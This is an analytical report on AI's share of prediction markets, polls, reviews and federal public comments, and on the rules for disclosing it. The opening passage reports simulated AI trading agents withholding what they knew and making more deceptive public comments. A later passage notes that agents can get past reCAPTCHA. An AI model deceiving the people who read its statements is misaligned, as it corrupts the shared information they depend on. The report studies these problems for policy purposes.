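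Longer trading and instructions to plan ahead made no detectable difference to prices. Letting the agents post public comments didn't either, which is more surprising because they could have solved every version by honestly stating what they knew. They often held back, and their public comments averaged 40 words while their private notes averaged 83.5. Telling agents the results of earlier markets also didn't improve prices, and it made their comments more deceptive.

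Galanis points out that theory predicts comments will have no effect, since rational traders would find the right price anyway. That reasoning can't explain the result in the hardest version, where most markets never found the right price.

Human traders might fail the same puzzle. The experiment didn't include any, but earlier laboratory studies found that most people manage at most two steps of reasoning about what others know. A notice that most of the traders were AI therefore wouldn't be enough reason to distrust a price.

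The experiment also provides little evidence on whether readers would benefit from knowing which models took part. Teams whose members differed more in capability had smaller errors in the worst markets but did no better in typical ones, and only four of the 12 teams from January used more than one model.

Real markets could correct such mistakes, because traders who keep losing money run out of it or leave, and anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by trading against it. The simulated markets had only three agents and at most nine rounds, and no one else could trade. The April models are also no longer the leading ones, and their successors may solve the hardest version.

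Until they do, a price near 50 cents is ambiguous in a market made up mostly of agents. The event may be a toss-up, or the traders may collectively have enough information to predict it but have failed to combine what they know. Galanis could tell the difference because he had chosen the facts, but a reader of a real market can't tell from the price or a list of the traders.

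## Declarations by contributors and publishers in polls and reviews

The simplest way to find out whether AI contributed to a poll or rating is for the contributor or publisher to declare it. A reviewer might tick a box marked "I used AI to write this review", and a pollster might state in its methods note that a model generated 500 of the responses. Contributors know whether they used AI but may want to hide it. Publishers know about their own use of AI, but they depend on detection or contributors' declarations to learn about anyone else's.

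### What pollsters have to declare

AAPOR, the US pollsters' association, amended its Code in June 2026 to cover AI. According to the AAPOR Code, words such as "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come primarily from human respondents, and researchers shouldn't use them for data created with AI. Anyone who releases results also has to state:

- whether the sample was AI-generated, and if it was mixed, that not all participants were human;
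- how any AI-generated responses were produced;
- the number of human responses from each source, such as a panel or a list of phone numbers;
- what checks they made for bots, invented profiles and repeat entries, or that they made none;
- what AI did in collecting or processing the data, and how researchers checked its work.

They should put this where readers can find it without following several links. Because of the word "primarily", a study with 600 human and 400 AI responses could apparently still be called a survey if the AI responses were identified.

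A task force had proposed the AI disclosures a month earlier in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), which sorts AI's work by role. Pollsters have to disclose AI that interviews people, stands in for respondents or analyses data. They needn't disclose AI that helped draft the questions or the final report, because readers can judge those for themselves. A second, optional tier covers the model's name and version, the prompts, the settings and the dates of use. The task force urges journals to make this tier compulsory.

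Leaving the model's name optional seems a mistake when AI answers the questions, because different models skew the results in different directions. The task force's difficulty is that pollsters who use another company's platform often can't find out which model it runs. The Insights Association's *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research and Data Analytics* (2026) sets a stricter rule for the market research industry, requiring members to disclose the model and version of any AI tool they use.

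The task force also advises against reporting the number of AI "instances", because they aren't independent and the number depends on technical details. This fits the effective sample size calculation, in which 400 copies of a model were equivalent to about two people. A label such as "based on 50,000 simulated voters" would impress readers without informing them. But the task force's sample wording for a simulated study begins with the fact that the results are based on 500 synthetic responses. In a mixed sample, readers do need the number of AI responses to work out how far those responses could have moved the total.

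Both documents deal mainly with AI that the researcher chose to use. If 50 of a pollster's 1,000 panel members secretly let an AI agent answer for them, the pollster will report 1,000 human responses in good faith. The Code requires pollsters to describe their checks for bots, but not to estimate how many bots got past them.

### A simulated poll in the news

On 19 March 2026, the Arkansas non-profit Heartland Forward published a "poll" on deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. The *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reported that 88% of Americans saw these deaths as a serious problem and that nearly 60% of "respondents" had experienced complications themselves or were close to someone who had. Only the last section explained that the research company Aaru had simulated thousands of individuals. The press release (Heartland Forward, 2026) was even less clear, describing the method in its closing notes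 as a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults".

Axios covered the launch the same day and reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. New Statesman (2026) confirms that the figure first ran without a label. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) now carries an editor's note explaining that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. But twelve days after the original story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated the 88% figure without mentioning simulation.

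The 88% may be close to the truth. The claim about complications is worse, because a simulated person hasn't been pregnant and has no friends who have. The "majority" who trust doctors was 52.6%. Simulated responses have no margin of error, but even in a random sample of 1,000 people it would be about 3 points, so a careful reporter might have hesitated to call that a majority.

AAPOR published its draft wording in *Call for Comments* (2026), six days after the first Axios story. Under the final version, Heartland Forward couldn't have used "poll" or "respondents", and would have had to report that it had zero human responses. A journalist could easily overlook the description of the method on the last page, but a zero next to the 88% would have been hard to miss.

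In a second case that month, reported in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, a pollster called the Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents, so agents made up 23% of the total. If the agents' answers differed from people's by 10 points, they moved the result by 2.3 points. A reader who took all 487 for a random sample of people would calculate a margin of error of 4.4 points, but the margin for 373 people is 5.1. The pollster did publish the numbers needed for these calculations.

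### What happens to a pollster who breaks the rules

The Code states that AAPOR expects all public opinion researchers to follow it, but only members have promised to. Under AAPOR's *Schedule of Procedures for Code Violations*, anyone can file a complaint against a member or non-member. A committee of three to five members investigates, and AAPOR's council decides. The council can censure members and non-members, publicly or privately, and can also suspend or expel members. It cannot fine anyone or make them withdraw a poll.

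The process can also be too slow to help voters. After the 2008 US primaries, AAPOR spent more than a year asking the polling firm Strategic Vision for its methods, then filed a complaint, received a partial answer and found the firm in violation (Research Live, *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure*).

Poll aggregators, which combine many polls into averages, can act faster. In August 2026, a firm called Median Strategies admitted that it had invented its polls as a "social experiment". PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* reports that the New York Times and the aggregator FiftyPlusOne had already excluded the polls because the firm hadn't disclosed basic facts such as who ran it.

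That defence failed against Wedgewood Polls, which lied more convincingly. It had a methodology statement and gave two names when FiftyPlusOne asked who ran it. One of the two had worked in polling before. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) explain in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that the firm also supplied fake raw data. It admitted the fraud on 20 October, after FiftyPlusOne had investigated that data and asked for comment. By then several aggregators had used its polls. Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reports in *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* that one of them removed 17 and that the polls had also appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 election races. Nobody has established that either firm used AI to invent its numbers, but a pollster could fake a declaration about AI just as easily.

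The Public Sentiment Institute's worst known offence didn't involve AI either. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Suspending two pollsters*, the firm reassigned some respondents from one candidate for governor of Florida to another, whose campaign had paid the firm. FiftyPlusOne permanently banned the pollster.

FiftyPlusOne also refuses any poll that includes AI-generated respondents, even if the pollster discloses them. Its *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) gives good statistical reasons, mainly that simulated results share errors with one another and perhaps with the polls used to produce them. But the policy has the awkward side effect that a pollster excluded for declaring 114 agents might have been included by calling them people.

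### Fake reviews and the law

The main US rule on reviews is the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), 16 CFR Part 465, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. It took effect in October 2024 and prohibits businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) gives AI-generated fakes as an example of reviews by someone who doesn't exist.

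The test is therefore whether a real customer had a real experience, regardless of who chose the words. The kettle's manufacturer breaks the rule if it has agents post 50 reviews under invented names, just as it would if its staff typed them. A customer who has a model tidy up an honest review does nothing wrong and doesn't need to mention the model. A customer who lets an agent invent the details probably isn't covered by the rule, because it applies to businesses.

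Shops that merely host reviews are mostly outside the FTC's ban on fake reviews. BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Reviews, Testimonials* (2024) notes exemptions for hosting reviews and for general requests to large groups of customers. A shop can therefore publish a manufacturer's fake reviews without breaking this part of the rule, as long as the shop didn't buy them.

The rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation. The FTC started with warnings, writing to ten companies in December 2025 about possible violations. Its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to say what they would do to comply.

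The same month, the FTC set aside the order in its best-known case about AI and reviews. The case was against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature added specific details the user hadn't supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews with it. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from offering such a service. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the complaint didn't allege that anyone had posted a fake review made with the tool. After a change of leadership, the FTC concluded that the complaint hadn't met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

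The reversal left the review rule intact, since the FTC had brought the case under its general powers, but it made the agency less likely to hold toolmakers responsible for what their users post. That leniency is reasonable for a general writing assistant. It is harder to defend for a feature that makes up a customer's experience from a product name, because an honest reviewer has little use for such a feature.

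The UK has gone further in making platforms responsible. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews, defined as reviews that claim to reflect a person's genuine experience but don't. It also bans reviews that hide a payment or other incentive. Sites that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove both. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

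The EU comes closest to composition disclosure. Since May 2022, traders that show consumer reviews have had to say whether and how they ensure that reviewers bought or used the product. A trader that doesn't check can comply by saying so, but it can't claim that its reviews are from real customers unless it takes reasonable steps to verify this. Shortly before the duty took effect, the European Commission and national authorities looked at 223 websites and found that 104 told consumers nothing about how they collected and processed reviews.

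| Review rules | Forbids | Requires someone to disclose | Requires disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Fake reviews by or for a business | Company insiders: their connection | No |
| UK | Fake reviews and hidden incentives | Reviewers: any incentive | No |
| EU | False reviews and unsupported claims that reviews are genuine | Traders: whether and how they check | No |

A shopper could not learn from any of the three how many of the kettle's 1,000 reviews came from AI. A shop in the EU could truthfully state that it matches every review to a purchase, even if AI agents had written all the reviews for real customers.

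### Do contributors declare their AI use?

Scientific publishing offers the best evidence, because many journals already require authors to declare AI use. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran Pangram's detector on 46,500 abstracts and 29,544 peer reviews submitted to its ten journals between 2021 and 2024. The detector found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts and 5% of the reviews from 2024. Fewer than 25% of the authors who used AI had disclosed it, although AACR required them to.

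Out of 1,000 submissions, the detector would flag 230, and fewer than 58 of those would include a declaration. A publisher that relied on declarations alone would estimate AI use at under 6%.

Some authors who didn't disclose AI use may not have meant to hide it. Pangram often flags human abstracts that an AI has only lightly refined, and an author who asked an AI to improve the grammar may not think of that as AI use. A form with the single question "Did you use AI?" will get different answers from one that lists translation, grammar, drafting and analysis separately.

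Banning AI use didn't work much better than requiring disclosure. After AACR banned reviewers from using language models in late 2023, the amount of AI text detected in reviews fell by half, then more than doubled over the following year. The reviewers ICML caught by using hidden instructions had also agreed not to use AI.

These authors and reviewers had given their names to an organisation that could reject their work. Survey respondents and shoppers risk less by answering falsely, so their declarations are probably even less complete.

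### The penalty for honesty

People trust you less if you disclose using AI, which is one reason to keep quiet about it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. Participants read about someone doing a task, such as a professor grading work or a designer making a logo, and rated how much they trusted that person. The researchers varied whether the person disclosed using AI, and disclosure lowered trust every time. Students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading about 16% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using AI about 20% less.

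Disclosing AI use lowered trust under every wording the researchers tried, including some that mentioned human checking. Compulsory disclosure lowered trust too. Trust fell less among people who liked technology. The researchers attribute the loss to people seeing AI use as not quite legitimate for such work.

One experiment also tested what happens when somebody else reveals the AI use. That lowered trust more than disclosing it did. Honesty is therefore the better policy for someone who expects to be found out. Suppose that disclosing costs a person *d* in lost trust, being exposed costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Disclosure pays only if:

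*p* × *e* > *d*

If being exposed for undisclosed AI use harms a contributor twice as much as disclosing it, disclosure serves their interests only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. For a two-line kettle review, that chance is close to zero.

The penalty for declaring AI use falls on honest reviewers, since a bot farm won't declare anything. Readers who see a few labelled reviews may also assume that people wrote the unlabelled ones, which would make the fakes more convincing.

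These results may not apply to reviews. Participants in the experiments judged a professional from whom they might expect personal effort, whereas a shopper may not care how much effort a stranger put into a product review. Some loss of trust is also justified. For example, an investor could be right to trust an analyst less after learning that AI did the analysis.

### Making honest answers cheaper

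If the shop kept reviewers' answers about AI use confidential, as exchanges do with algorithm codes, and published only the total, reviewers wouldn't lose shoppers' trust by answering. Reviewers would still have to believe that the shop won't quietly give their reviews less weight.

If they don't, statisticians have a trick for embarrassing questions called *randomised response*, which goes back to Stanley Warner in 1965. In one version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person, but the pollster can still work out the total:

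AI share = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1

If 60% of 1,000 respondents say "yes", about 20% used AI. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question that everybody answered truthfully, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points instead of 2.5. The method also works only if whoever fills in the form follows the instructions, which an agent working for a bot farm has no reason to do.

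Another reply is to make disclosure routine. If every review form asked what AI had done, with "fixed my grammar" as one of the options, a declaration would no longer single anyone out. Schilke and Reimann's finding on compulsory disclosure suggests that a rule alone won't achieve this. But someone who reads one compulsory disclosure in an experiment may react differently from a shopper who has seen thousands, and the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal. Pollsters may be the first to find out whether it does, because the AAPOR Code requires them to state what AI did even when it only sorted the written answers.

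Random audits raise the chance of exposure, but they are a weak deterrent for individuals. If the shop audits 5% of reviews and each audit uncovers undeclared AI use 80% of the time, the chance of exposure is 4%, so the punishment has to be at least 25 times as bad as disclosure to deter a reviewer. Some honest reviewers would also be accused, because the auditor would usually have only a style detector and the reviewer's word as evidence.

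Audits are much better at testing a publisher's claim about the whole signal. Suppose a pollster declares 1,000 human respondents, but 100 of them don't exist. An auditor who picks 50 at random has more than a 99% chance of including at least one invented respondent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995). Some real people wouldn't reply, so the auditor would have to compare the response rate with the normal rate. An AI agent might also answer e-mails for an invented respondent. Phone calls to numbers on the original sampling list, or visits to a few respondents, would be harder to fake.

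Under the AAPOR Code, pollsters should describe their checks, including any recontacting of respondents, and members should share anonymised data on request. The Code doesn't provide for anyone outside the firm to recontact respondents. An aggregator could make independent recontacting a condition of including a new pollster. A genuine firm could meet that condition with a few dozen phone calls, but Wedgewood would have found it difficult.

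## Public comments and the agencies that read them

A pollster has to know how many separate people answered. An agency that reads public comments mainly has to know what they argued. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets out how most federal agencies make regulations. The usual process, called *notice and comment*, has four steps:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule and the main facts behind it.
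2. Anyone can send a comment, usually through Regulations.gov, which files it in the rule's *docket* (the public record of that proposal).
3. The agency considers the comments and may change the rule.
4. It publishes the final rule, explains its reasons and answers the significant comments.

A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem. A single comment that exposes a faulty measurement can therefore matter more in court than a million comments that say only "I oppose this". *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), by two former federal officials who answered public comments, points out that the APA doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. In Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026), Stuart Shapiro, formerly of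 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), says that comment periods are "not a plebiscite" and that no administration lets the totals affect its final decision.

Marcum and Paine note that a docket with more than 100,000 comments still tends to attract press coverage, and that the total can serve as a rough gauge of support or opposition. Such dockets are rare but becoming less so. Agencies published about 46,000 comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Organised campaigns were submitting large numbers of comments long before AI could write them. Language models can't explain the first increase, and ChatGPT was available for only the last three years of the final period.

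### The FCC's 22 million comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs its own comment site, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. Those rules stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General published an investigation that found nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Most of the fake comments came from two operations on opposite sides. Broadband companies funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters through online marketing, but nearly all submitted people's names and addresses without consent. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against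 repeal under invented names.

Marcum and Paine describe the comments as largely the result of a "bot-farm scheme". That description fits the student better than the contractors, whose fraud was falsely claiming that real people had agreed to the comments. Neither operation needed a language model, so a perfect AI detector would have found almost nothing. The industry's fake comments cost about 50 cents each, which suggests that the cost of writing them wasn't much of an obstacle even then.

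The two operations also nearly cancelled each other out. Of these fake comments, 52% supported repeal and 48% opposed it, which looks like a divided public. An observer who checked the FCC's docket only for a suspicious lean to one side could have missed that about four in five comments were fake.

### Southern California's gas appliance rule

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in much of Southern California. In 2025 it considered a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances, received about 20,000 emails against it, and rejected it. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes all of these emails as AI-generated and cites a Los Angeles Times report. CiviClick, the advocacy firm involved, denies wrongdoing.

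The agency contacted 172 of the people whose names were on the emails. Few replied, and three said they hadn't written. If the 172 were a random sample, three false names would imply about 350 among the 20,000 emails. That is a minimum, because many who didn't reply might also have denied writing. If only ten people replied, three denials would be 30% of the replies, or 6,000 emails. But people angry about the use of their name are probably more likely to reply, and some who deny writing may have forgotten pressing a button on a campaign page.

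The replies are good evidence that some names were false, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many. If the agency had kept telephoning until all 172 people responded, it could have estimated the share of false names to within about 7 or 8 percentage points.

The denials also don't show whether AI wrote the emails, because a resident who opposed the rule and let a campaign tool draft the message would have confirmed it as their own. Many users of the tobacco company's tool in the EU consultation might have done the same. The denials don't show that the emails changed the result, either. The board's members are mostly local elected officials, who may well pay more attention to 20,000 emails than a federal agency would, but they could have had other reasons to reject the rule.

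### One submission, 999,999 comments

Readers of Regulations.gov couldn't rely on its comment totals until September 2026. Any commenter who attached a file could state that it contained comments from more than one person or organisation and enter a number of up to 999,999, which the site added to the docket's total.

In July 2026, Abigail Haddad and Christopher Marcum tested whether a single submission could inflate the comment count on a proposal about wilderness on public land. Their post, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), reports that the docket showed 310 comments on the morning of 16 July. They submitted one comment and entered 999,999 as the number of comments it represented. The next day the docket showed more than a million.

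Haddad and Marcum were mainly disputing a widely reported count of comments on an OMB proposal about federal research grants. McKenzie (2026), writing for a science policy news service, put the total at 496,769. Haddad and Marcum suspected the true number was close to the roughly 50,000 comments OMB had posted by then. They were right that the total was inflated, but OMB has now posted 164,654 comments, far more than they guessed.

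In a follow-up, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, has fixed the problem. They compared archived copies of the site's code and found that GSA removed the question on 4 September. By 10 September it had relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones. GSA didn't correct the old totals.

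The two also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules from before the fix. In most, the numbers received and posted were close. The table gives some of the largest gaps they found, in that sample and elsewhere:

| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness on public land | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the analysts' own test |
| OMB research grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries |
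| Safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably inflated entries, but unproven |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) water rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | Mass campaigns, for which the EPA posts one sample letter |

The last row is from after the fix, so a large gap doesn't prove cheating. An agency can receive 10,000 identical letters and post only one.

The new total is more accurate, but it still isn't a count of people. A petition with 10,000 signatures in one file now adds one to the total, and a person who submits the same letter 50 times adds 50. A reader who commented on the July post had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that was said to represent more than 99 comments. He found inflated numbers only from groups that weren't legitimate organisations, because established ones don't want officials to catch them lying. He warned that without the question, campaigns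 will send supporters to the site one by one, which makes more work for officials. He proposed letting registered organisations upload their members' comments together.

GSA could publish the number of submissions and, separately, the number of supporters each named organisation claims. This seems a better long-term answer than a single total. Readers could then decide how far to trust each claim, but neither number would show how many comments came from AI.

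### The bulk interface

Regulations.gov already had something like the reader's proposal. GSA (2021) announced a redesigned site with two changes meant to deal with automated comments. The ordinary form gained the reCAPTCHA test, and organisations could submit supporters' comments in bulk through a separate programming interface, but only after a commercial identity service had verified the organisations. If an agency later suspected that one of these comments carried a false name, it could trace the comment to the organisation that submitted it.

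GSA official Virginia Huth explained that until then "we simply don't know the source of these comments". The interface only partly solved that problem, because a verified organisation could still upload invented supporters, and the records didn't show whether a model had written the letters. But the records did identify the operator, and often the principal, which watermarks and style detectors can rarely do. Organisations concerned about their reputation also had a reason to be careful about the names they submitted.

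In August 2025 GSA disabled the interface for advocacy groups and other outside organisations, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). Their supporters could still comment directly on Regulations.gov.

Closing the interface probably made dockets harder to interpret. A campaign with 10,000 supporters can ask each of them to paste a letter into the public form, and the agency then sees 10,000 apparently unconnected people. The closure took away an efficient way for honest campaigns to identify themselves, but it does little to hinder dishonest ones, because an AI agent that can get past reCAPTCHA can use the same form without naming its operator.

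### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives have proposed the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), or H.R. 9643, which would give agencies new duties concerning two kinds of comment. A "mass comment" is part of an organised submission of many identical or "substantively identical" comments from different signatories. A "computer-generated" comment gets its substance primarily from software, including AI, rather than from a human being.

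The bill as introduced in June would require agencies to:

- verify "to the greatest extent possible", at the moment of submission, that a human being is submitting each electronic comment;
- label mass comments in a form that both people and software can read;
- set a policy within a year on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments.

As introduced, H.R. 9643 would also have let an agency post one sample of a mass comment instead of every copy, if it stated how many submissions the sample represented. That count would have been a modest disclosure of what made up the public response. In July, James Comer, who chairs the House oversight committee, offered a replacement text that drops both the permission and the count. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), keeps the label, which would tell readers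 that a letter belonged to a campaign but not how many supporters the campaign had.

The definition of "computer-generated" is sensible in principle because it depends on substance, so it excludes a comment whose author only had a model correct the grammar of their own argument. But it is hard to apply because the agency receives only the finished text. In the tests described earlier, frontier models did well at telling whether a person or an AI had supplied the ideas, but those documents were much longer than a typical comment. The definition is also hard to apply to a campaign tool that turns a few ticked boxes into a page of argument, because the person supplied the position and the software supplied most of the reasons.

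The bill requires a label only for mass comments. If a company had AI agents write 10,000 letters under invented names, each with its own wording and arguments, the letters might not count as "substantively identical" and so might carry no label. If ordinary members of a union or church all sent the same honest letter, their comments would be labeled. Oddly, agencies would have to set their policy on computer-generated comments within a year, while the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would have two years to recommend how to identify them.

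Like reCAPTCHA, the human check wouldn't show who wrote a comment, and a disabled person who relies on an agent to fill in forms might fail it. The bill also lets OMB decide, through guidance, how strict the check should be. The phrase "to the greatest extent possible" could mean a slightly harder puzzle or a demand for identity documents. Requiring documents would end anonymous commenting and could raise free speech objections.

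Public Citizen wants better ways to identify fraudulent comments, but Skerry explains that it opposes any solution that would restrict participation or stop people from using AI to write or edit their comments. Both versions of the bill state that mass comments are a vital part of rulemaking and that nothing in the bill affects how agencies consider them.

The oversight committee approved the bill in July 2026 by 24 votes to 19. Only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it, according to the political data service Legis1. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it for it to become law.

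### The Administrative Conference

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure but can't compel them to act. In 2021 it made recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It suggested that the General Services Administration provide a shared tool for finding duplicates, and that agencies let people request the removal of comments filed in their name by someone else. It also recommended that agencies note in the docket when they flag or remove a comment as computer-generated or falsely attributed.

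That last suggestion would help outsiders, because they could count the notes. But it depends on the agency noticing the problem, and a person whose name appears on a false comment is unlikely to find the comment among thousands.

ACUS has returned to the subject. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) reports that in April ACUS was looking for a consultant to study how agencies process comments. In October, ACUS asked the public for advice. PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026) gives the deadline for replies as 28 December 2026.

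Without any new technology, an agency could publish a more informative summary of a docket, giving the number of submissions, the number of clearly different texts, the organisation behind each known campaign, and the results of contacting a random sample of commenters. Contacting a sample would have exposed the fake comments sent to the FCC, because people whose names a contractor had used could have said they didn't write the comments, and invented people couldn't have replied.

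### AI that sorts the comments

Agencies also use AI to read the comments they receive. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative AI tool to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has used AI on comments about Head Start, a programme for young children. HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* describes software that tagged passages and drafted summaries by topic.

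Software that sorts comments by topic helps an agency find the arguments it has to answer. When it sorts them by support instead, it produces a head count that the APA doesn't require, and its mistakes can change the result. Suppose 10,000 people write their own comments on a rule, with 5,200 in favour and 4,800 against. The software misreads 10% of supporters as opponents, because many of them complain that the rule doesn't go far enough, but it misreads only 2% of opponents as supporters. It then reports 4,776 in favour and 5,224 against, which reverses the majority.

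Errors in summaries are harder to measure. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), Jordan Ascher of the policy group Governing for Impact argues that agencies shouldn't use a model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing the work. Summarizing thousands of comments may be such a case, because the obvious way to find what a summary omits is to read the comments. Ascher suggests two tests that take less work. An agency could run the model on the comments from an old rule and compare the result with what its staff wrote at the time. For a new rule, staff could pick a sample of significant comments themselves and check that the summary covers them.

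The second test is worth doing, but a clean result doesn't rule out many omissions. If staff check 100 randomly chosen significant comments and find that the summary covers all of them, the true omission rate could still be as high as 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 2,000 significant comments, the summary might have missed 60. Many of those would repeat points that other people made, so the agency would still see the argument. The points most at risk are those that only one person raised, such as a mistake in a table that an engineer noticed. Running the model several times, as Ascher recommends, would catch random omissions but not a kind of argument that the model consistently fails to recognise.

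Human review can also become a formality. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment, according to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. At that speed, one official could review the 164,654 comments OMB received on research grants in 27 minutes. The EPA has announced that it will use AI to help sort comments and will require people to supervise throughout.

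### AI that drafts the rules

Some agencies want AI to write the regulations too. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that, according to experts on a July 2026 panel, federal employees have used AI for years in developing regulations. The Department of Transportation now plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Skerry quotes its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, as saying that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we don't even need a very good rule". The department has already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule, according to one staff member cited by Undark (2026).

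People who comment on a proposed rule assume that someone at the agency had reasons for it and can change their mind. If one AI model wrote the proposal and another summarises the objections, commenters need to know where in the process an official made a decision. An official who spends weeks testing and rewriting an AI draft may still produce a better rule than one who copies last year's text.

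### What the inventories disclose

Since 2022, US law has required agencies to keep a public inventory of how they use AI. The CDC's entry in the HHS inventory, *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review*, describes software that groups similar comments so staff can review them faster. Staff still read every comment. The entry lists the software as in development.

In Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, there is a list of questions that the public should put to agencies. The CDC entry answers some of them:

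| Question | Answer in the CDC entry |
|---|---|
| What did the agency use AI for? | Grouping similar comments |
| Which product did it use? | An in-house tool that can use open-source language models; no model named |
| What prompts did it use? | None given |
| What did the AI produce? | Clusters of comments; no examples |
| How did staff use the output? | To organise their own reading of every comment |
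| How did staff check its quality? | No test results |

The entry also doesn't name any rule for which the CDC used the tool, so someone who commented on a particular proposal can't tell whether software sorted their letter. Lee describes software that judges whether people support a rule, which is different from grouping comments by theme. The CDC may have two tools, or it may have changed the one it had. The Head Start entry is more useful in one respect, since it identifies the specific proposal for which the software was used.

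The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for more detail about each tool a government body uses. A record covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into a decision, how staff can oversee it, which model and data it uses, and what risks the body has identified. This would fill several gaps in the CDC's table. But each record covers a tool rather than the individual decisions it contributes to, so a department could describe its comment sorter thoroughly without disclosing which consultations it had sorted.

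Inventories therefore work best as an index. If the notice for each final rule named the tool, the model version, the stage at which staff used it and the results of any checks, a commenter could connect the inventory's general description to the decision that affected them. This would add a paragraph or two to a document that often runs to hundreds of pages.

### What the APA may already require

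Ascher argues that agencies may already be required to publish such a paragraph. Courts have long read the APA as requiring an agency to reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule, including its data and assumptions. They have also required agencies that rely on computer models, such as pollution forecasts, to explain how the model works and defend it against challenges. Ascher and Lewis extend this to language models, arguing that an agency that relies on one must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable.

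Their argument is stronger for some uses than for others. A model that decides which objections deserve an answer affects the substance of the rule much as a pollution forecast does. Ascher and Lewis also cite a federal appeals court's warning that an agency may fail in its duty to consider comments if it depends on "severely skewed" summaries by its staff. A skewed summary would seem no more acceptable if software wrote it. The argument is weaker for a tool that only groups similar letters, because it organizes the comments for staff who then read them all. Ascher concedes that the disclosure rules may not cover every use, and Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional.

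An agency may be unable to explain its model even if it wants to. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment argues that courts need at least some information about how a model was trained to judge whether improper factors influenced it, and that the federal rules for buying commercial products make this information hard to get. The agency could still disclose its prompts and tests and the model's output, which probably reveal more about a particular summary than a list of training data would.

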